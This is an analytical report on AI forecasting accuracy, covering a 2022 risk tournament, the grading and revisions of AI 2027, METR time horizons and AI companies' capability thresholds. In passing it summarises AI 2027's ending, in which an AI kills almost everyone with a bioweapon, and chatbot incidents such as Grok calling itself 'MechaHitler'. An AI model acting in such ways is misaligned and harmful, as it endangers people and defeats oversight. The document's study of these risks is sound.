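The two sides may disagree more about speed than about the eventual danger. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a severe fall in human well-being, and the concerned participants gave 40%. If the sceptics expect the danger centuries from now, the argument would be hard to settle with any question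 that resolves by 2030.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
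|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But they weren't independent, because one mistake about the general pace of AI could explain all four. The evidence favouring the experts is therefore much weaker than 65 to 1, perhaps closer to the two- to fourfold ratio on a single question.

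The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts did better on AI partly because they tend to expect rapid change in their own fields. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple reference forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

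### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly above 10%.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
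|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert baseline scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

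The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time, mostly because of the weapons forecast. Many forecasters had not expected AI to give meaningful help to non-experts. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

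The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of its forecasts with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most panellists gave. It reached 94% by September. Most panellists expected AI to manage tasks that take people three hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July.

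Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts came closer but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His conclusions cover only some of the panel's questions, and not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may prove too high.

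The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up.

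### What this says about catastrophe forecasts

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated AI's dangers. One of the main arguments for low risk in the 2022 tournament was that sufficiently advanced AI would not arrive in time, and progress since then has weakened that argument. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2100 a 0.225% chance, but 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. A superforecaster who now expects such intelligence sooner should raise their risk forecast. The surprise about weapons assistance is even more relevant, because it concerns a way AI could kill large numbers of people.

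But speed explains only a small part of the disagreement. Under the same assumption, the AI experts in the same survey raised their forecast from 2% to 6%. Their forecast was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen once powerful AI existed, including whether people could control it, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

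The same evidence about the speed of AI progress can move two people's forecasts by different amounts because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is at each speed. Suppose both raise their chance of fast progress from 40% to 80% after the events of 2025 and 2026. One gives a catastrophe a 10% chance if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow, so their overall forecast rises from 5.2% to 8.4%. The other gives 0.2% and 0.1%, so their overall forecast rises from 0.14% to 0.18%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence about speed, but it has not tested their conditional forecasts, where they differ most.

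Individual forecasters' accuracy also doesn't support either side's view of the long-term risk. In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. These results cover only a few years and a few dozen questions, but they provide no clear basis for trusting one group's extinction forecasts over another's.

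General forecasting skill may not carry over to existential risk. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that forecasts on about a million resolved questions from four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much of this skill carries over to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. Conditional forecasts are the kind that connect a benchmark to a catastrophe.

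One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration suggested that the concerned side relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone who expects a break with history has to, since the historical record can only support the other side. Another thought this was probably right but defended the sceptics on the grounds that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good predictions. Both points are fair, but the sceptics' record on AI is now a weaker reason to defer to them than it was in 2023. Trusting history worked well for them on most questions but badly on the pace of AI, which is the subject of the dispute.

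One of the tournament's other questions resolving in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. The answer would depend on Bostrom's judgement and would not show whether such a system is dangerous.

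## AI 2027 and its authors' gradings and revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, a leading American AI company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Its AI can replace its best programmers by March 2027 and surpasses people at every intellectual task by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings. If OpenBrain keeps racing China, its AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down for a few months and changes its methods, its AI turns out to be safe.

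AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. They have graded the scenario twice and revised their forecast dates several times, first making them later and then earlier.

### What the scenario predicted

The story is mostly prose, with a panel of figures beside it. For 2026, the panel lists $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain and 38 gigawatts of peak power use by AI worldwide. The prose also contains figures. For example, in early 2026, AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. The table compares some of the predictions for 2025 with what the authors later found.

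| Prediction | Date in the scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software test | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | Late 2025 | OpenAI, about $20 billion |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |

Other predictions are more open to dispute. AI 2027 predicted that late 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors could not decide whether this counted, because a footnote excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and users had partly encouraged Grok.

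AI 2027 gives no overall probability for its story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said the authors wanted to include as much detail as they could while staying plausible. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, and he recalled giving only about 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI develops. But a story made only of likely events would also mislead. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month is unlikely in any given month, but has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years.

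When the authors began writing AI 2027 in early 2024, Kokotajlo gave superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they left them in 2027.

### Grading by pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a "pace of progress" for each quantitative prediction rather than marking predictions right or wrong. A pace of 1 means the world is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast.

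For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after about two months, but OpenAI took about six. The pace is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. If the scenario's date had been July, the pace would have been 0.5, so a single month matters a great deal over such short periods.

In February 2026 the authors estimated overall progress at roughly 65% of AI 2027's pace. They averaged the numbers within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then combined the categories. Averaging all the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Both are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

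Suppose, for example, that seven predictions about computing power each have a pace of 1, and eight others, in four categories of two, each have a pace of 0.5. The average over predictions is 0.73, but the average over categories is 0.60. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because they consider computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. They chose the less flattering figure and published the others, which is some evidence that they did not pick a method to make themselves look good.

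The authors also use the pace to forecast. They take the time from the scenario's publication to an event in the story and divide it by the pace. In decimal years, the scenario came out at 2025.25 and automates coding at about 2027.0, so a pace of 0.65 gives:

2025.25 + (2027.0 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 2027.9

In the scenario, superintelligence comes a year after coding automation. If the pace stayed constant, coding automation would come in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The authors expected the pace to fall as companies found it harder to add computing power and staff, and with their model they moved the dates to about mid-2028 and mid-2030, respectively.

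The pace is useful for tracking how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. Two predictions with paces of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1, so two large errors can look like perfect accuracy. The pace also depends on knowing where things stood at the start. The authors later lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario, so AI appeared to have made almost no progress on this measure, even though it had made progress by their revised figures.

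### The time horizon and a faulty graph

One of the most important numbers in the authors' forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. METR measures it in four steps:

1. Pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. Where this isn't possible, estimate the time.
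2. Have the AI agent try each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need.
4. Read off the task length at which the chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the agent usually finishes them much faster. These tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most office work depends on other people and on knowledge of the organisation, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do every two-hour job.

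*AI 2027* extended the trend in time horizons to predict when AI would replace programmers. A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of its model in June 2025. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 45), so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for AI to replace programmers was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

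Titotal also showed that a different curve fitted the same data about equally well but predicted a time horizon of only a few months by 2030, whereas the type of curve used in AI 2027 reached infinity before then. With so few data points, the prediction depended largely on the choice of curve.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" but defended the idea that doublings get easier. He argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. He called the model the least bad one available and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in it. He first wrote that the critique did not significantly change their median, then added that the resulting corrections might. The next month he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the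 model.

The critique shows that the model is weak evidence for the authors' dates, because its output depends heavily on their judgement. The dates could still be right, since a good forecaster can reach a sensible date with a poor model.

Titotal's check of a graph affected the grading more directly. The authors had shared the graph, which showed rising time horizons, to illustrate their forecast, and they plotted new AI systems on it as they came out. The curve did not come from any version of their model. Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative and drew new curves from runs of the model in which AI replaces programmers in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 story.

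In February 2026, AI's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of this kind, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph. On this measure, the forecast was either slightly too slow or much too fast, depending on which comparison is used. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures. The model is better evidence of what they believed in April 2025, but the graph is what readers saw. A fair record would keep 0.66 as the grade of the published forecast and list 1.04 separately, because the authors chose the runs after titotal's complaint.

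The time horizons have also changed. In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

| Measure | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), 50% horizon | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
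| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

At the old doubling time, the horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year, and at the new one it grows 6.9-fold. METR attributes the change mainly to the new mix of tasks. The AI systems were the same, but the estimated horizons fell for the older ones and rose for most of the newer ones. A forecast that an AI would reach a three-hour horizon by the end of August 2025 would have failed on the figures available then and succeeded on the revised ones. Such a forecast would therefore need to specify which version of the data it uses, as a forecast based on unemployment figures does.

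METR corrected another mistake in its calculations in March 2026. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because too few of its tasks were long enough to challenge the best systems. A forecaster who had chosen a threshold of several weeks could no longer rely on METR's measurements to resolve the forecast.

### The August regrade

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. At those speeds, the same formula places coding automation between about March and October 2027. Kokotajlo used 75%, which gives mid-2027.

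More of the scenario's predictions had come due by then, but the authors had also changed what they graded. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. They left out the leading Chinese company's computing power for lack of data. They also split their estimate of how much AI speeds up research into one figure for publicly available AI and another for AI inside companies.

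Dropping the mid-2025 benchmarks probably raised the grade, because SWE-bench scores had risen only 2.5 points from 72%, when the scenario predicted a rise of 13 points. Dropping the computing predictions may have lowered it, since those were mostly on pace. So readers can't tell how much of the grade's rise from 65% reflects faster progress. The authors could have shown how much by also grading the August data with the February list and weights.

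Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is progressing now, but a record of the scenario's accuracy has to keep them, because a prediction that failed in mid-2025 still counts as a failure a year later.

The prose predictions had mixed results. The authors thought the scenario's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", mostly was not. As far as they knew, China's government had not merged its AI projects. They also doubted that the leading American companies had reached the level of security the scenario gave OpenBrain. The scenario put the best Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain, which they judged basically right because the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about seven months.

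That index, which Epoch AI publishes, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing AI systems that took several of them, and gives more credit for doing well on the hard ones. An AI that never took an old, easy test can therefore be scored on the same scale as one that took mostly old, easy tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. The points have no meaning outside the scale, and the index measures ability on tests rather than danger.

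The authors also used a new method to forecast when AI would automate coding, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI as without it, and that they would be working 20 times as fast once AI could replace them. He assumed that the gain, the speed-up minus one, would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automation of coding in May 2028.

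The result depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. If it were 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, the date would be September 2027. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be around April 2030. The authors found it encouraging that this method, the time-horizon method and one based on company revenue gave similar dates. However, they chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views.

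### Later, then earlier

The table shows the dates by which the two main authors thought each milestone was 50% likely to have arrived. They define AGI as AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using it.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
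|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI 2027's authors moved their dates later in 2025 because they had corrected their models and progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why they moved the dates earlier again in April 2026. New AI systems had kept to the faster recent trend in time horizons, and METR's version 1.1 had made that trend look faster still. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the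 time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree much more than their medians suggest. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. If none has arrived by April 2030, that will count much more heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast than against Lifland's.

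The largest surprise came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which they judged to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given this a less than 4% chance.

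All of them now expected a company to be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August Lifland had written that his original 2030 median for replacing programmers looked better than his old model's estimate of December 2028, but by November even December 2028 looked too late.

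Giving something under a 4% chance is a serious forecasting failure if it happens, but the event here is itself an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the speed were 1.3 times that rate, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which is far less remarkable. The later section on scoring shows how to test whether a series of revisions like this is reasonable.

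The authors have an interest in being heard. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the group's November update called for a pause. Early dates help that cause. But the authors publicly moved their dates later throughout 2025, when the scenario was attracting the most attention. People interested only in alarm probably would not have done that.

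### How a most likely year became a retreat

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had moved their predicted date for the end of the world back by several years. The newspapers were wrong partly because they confused the mode, which is the single most likely year, with the median, which is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The median is 2029, because the cumulative probability is 40% at the end of 2028 and 52% at the end of 2029. A journalist who compares the mode from one article with the median from another will report a two-year delay, although the forecast has not changed.

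When they published *AI 2027*, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared 2027 with output from the group's new model. The newspapers also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site used Lifland's assumptions by default, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo.

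The error persisted into October 2026, when Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median had actually moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and he had since brought his forecasts forward twice.

The newspapers were right that the authors had moved their dates later, by almost three years in Kokotajlo's case and about four in Lifland's. The authors also contributed to the confusion by putting the mode in the title and, as they admit, not reporting their old medians very prominently. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a note to the scenario about the difference between mode and median. They have also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's dates first.

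### A change of target

Until August 2026, the authors had not settled whether their forecasts should allow for deliberate slowdowns in AI development. Their supporting documents implied that the forecasts did, but some of the authors assumed there would be no slowdowns. The AI Futures Project then decided that all its forecasts would assume that AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible", which the authors think is more informative than guessing how governments will act.

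This new target makes the old and new medians harder to compare. An author who had allowed for slowdowns would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI. The authors also edited their supporting documents to match the decision. They announced the change, but anyone scoring the earlier forecasts needs the earlier wording.

Because the new forecasts are conditional, nobody could score them if governments slowed AI development, which is what the authors are campaigning for.

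The condition is also vague. Almost any company could develop AI faster by spending more or testing less, so after a failed forecast someone could always argue that development had not been as fast as feasible. The November update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is easier to judge, but a resolver would still need to know how many months of delay count as substantial.

The authors could avoid much of this by also publishing an unconditional probability. Suppose they think an Automated Coder has a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%, which anyone could score whatever governments did.

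### Other people's grades

FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company, has also tried to judge the scenario. It had contributed its own dates to the research behind *AI 2027*, with a median of 2032 for AI that outperforms the best programmers at AI companies. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one forecaster moved the date to 2031 and noted that many of the scenario's events had "started to come true".

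One of his examples is strong. AI 2027 predicted that AI trained to write code would also become good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that its ability to do so had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

Another comparison is much looser. In May 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge later blocked. The political motives may be similar, but a government blacklisting a company is different from a company sidelining its staff. A long story has so many details that a sympathetic reader will always find some resemblances. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details were right.

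A tracker independent of the authors is more systematic. Its creator, an AI adviser in Hamburg, extracted 53 predictions from the scenario and gave each a status. About a year after publication, the results were as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's creator counts 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody can test yet. Among only those rated confirmed, ahead or behind, 17 of 21 (81%) are confirmed or ahead. "On track" and "emerging" are guesses about predictions whose deadlines may not have passed. The creator noticed that predictions about security and politics tended to come true earlier than those about AI's abilities, but someone else might have extracted a different 53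 predictions. The tracker also uses the authors' own grading as a reference point where possible, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

Self-grading is not always generous. *AI 2027*'s authors published a spreadsheet of their estimates and chose the lower of their two February averages. Outside grading is not always careful either, since titotal found errors that earlier reviewers had missed. An outside grader is most useful when the authors have agreed beforehand on the list of predictions, the weights and the data. *AI 2027* had no such agreement, but its numbers were concrete enough for graders to see that it had mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, whereas most of the forecasts that Todd scored had predicted slower progress than occurred.

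The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a simpler system. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition marks them as hits, partial hits or misses. The publishers never edit the wording afterwards. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This is a success rate of 48% if partial hits count for nothing, or 57% if they count as half. The gap is largest for the 2025 predictions, where the two rates are 20% and 45%.

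This system penalizes late events more than the pace grade does. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked the prediction as a miss in 2019 and kept that mark when chips became central to US export controls in 2022. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than *AI 2027* predicted. That would also be a miss under these rules, but it gets a pace of 0.33 in the grading of *AI 2027*.

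A success rate of 48% could be excellent or poor, depending on how likely the events were. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern unlikely events. That may be true, but it did not publish probabilities for them. With the same 33 hits, it would have been well calibrated if it had given each prediction a 48% chance (a Brier score of 0.25, counting partial hits as misses) and badly overconfident if it had given each a 90% chance (a score of 0.43).

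## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies' safety policies use if-then triggers instead of dates like those in *AI 2027*. Once a model gains a specified dangerous capability, the company must have a specified safeguard in place or hold the model back. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one.

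A company can break such a rule by failing to notice that a model can do X, or by noticing but not putting Y in place. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a safeguard came in time unless they know when the model gained the ability.

### Choosing a threshold

In late 2024 Karnofsky noted that companies had published thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He proposed that a good "tripwire" should meet five conditions:

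- An AI with the ability would plausibly threaten society if its developer released it without special safeguards.
- The safeguards are difficult to build or expensive.
- Without them, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is concrete enough to guide the design of a test.
- AI might gain the ability fairly soon.

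The condition about safeguards explains why a company would wait for a threshold. It can adopt an easy safeguard as soon as a danger seems plausible. But protecting a model from theft by a foreign government takes long preparation and slows research, so a company wants some evidence before fully committing to it. The condition about damage excludes many kinds of fraud, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

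Karnofsky also wants each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could practically run. For biological weapons, an AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Companies' policies used much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these questions almost certainly can't guide an amateur, but one that answers them correctly may or may not be able to.

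### One danger in three policies

All three leading companies have a threshold for AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons. The table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI rewrote in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach a year later. For Google DeepMind, the table uses the wording Karnofsky quoted in 2024, but the company has since revised its framework.

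| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | AI gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | AI can significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats |
| Measure | No fixed test | Tests and expert judgement, chosen by the company | The company's own early-warning tests |
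| Resolver | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company |
| Deadline | None | None | None |

Whether a model has crossed the threshold depends on what "significantly" and "meaningful" mean, and none of the three definitions quantifies them. Suppose AI raises an amateur's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The chance has tripled but is still tiny, so two honest resolvers could disagree about whether the help was significant. A company could avoid this by stating in advance what test result would count as crossing the threshold, for example that at least 20 of 100 amateurs finish the harmless task with the AI's help and no more than 5 of 100 finish it with a search engine.

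A threshold for action needs a time limit for checking and reporting, but not a predicted date. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination.

Anthropic sets deadlines for its own safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build a method of finding "jailbreaks", tricks that get around a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and announced in October that it had. Anthropic judged the result itself and gave no numerical probability, but the goal could have failed because it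 specified an event, a comparison and a deadline.

### Scores for twelve policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

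| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

One criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. A company might say that it accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models help someone kill a thousand people. From that it could derive two measurable thresholds, one for the model's ability and one for the safeguards. For example, if 20% of amateurs can finish the test task, the filters must stop 99.9% of attempts to get such help. Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, and many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

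Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised, not whether they did it. Their benchmark came from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, so a low score partly measures how much a policy differs from the assessors' own proposal. But anyone can check the finding on risk tolerance by looking for a number in the policies.

California law may discourage AI companies from setting precise thresholds. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to "consider" a pause is harder to fine than one that promises to pause when 20 out of 100 amateurs succeed.

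### The case for judgement

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024. It explained that predefined tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

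This argument is serious because AI has exhausted many tests within a year or two. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, the company's best tests of AI research tasks could no longer measure improvement. A threshold tied to those tests would have become useless or misleading.

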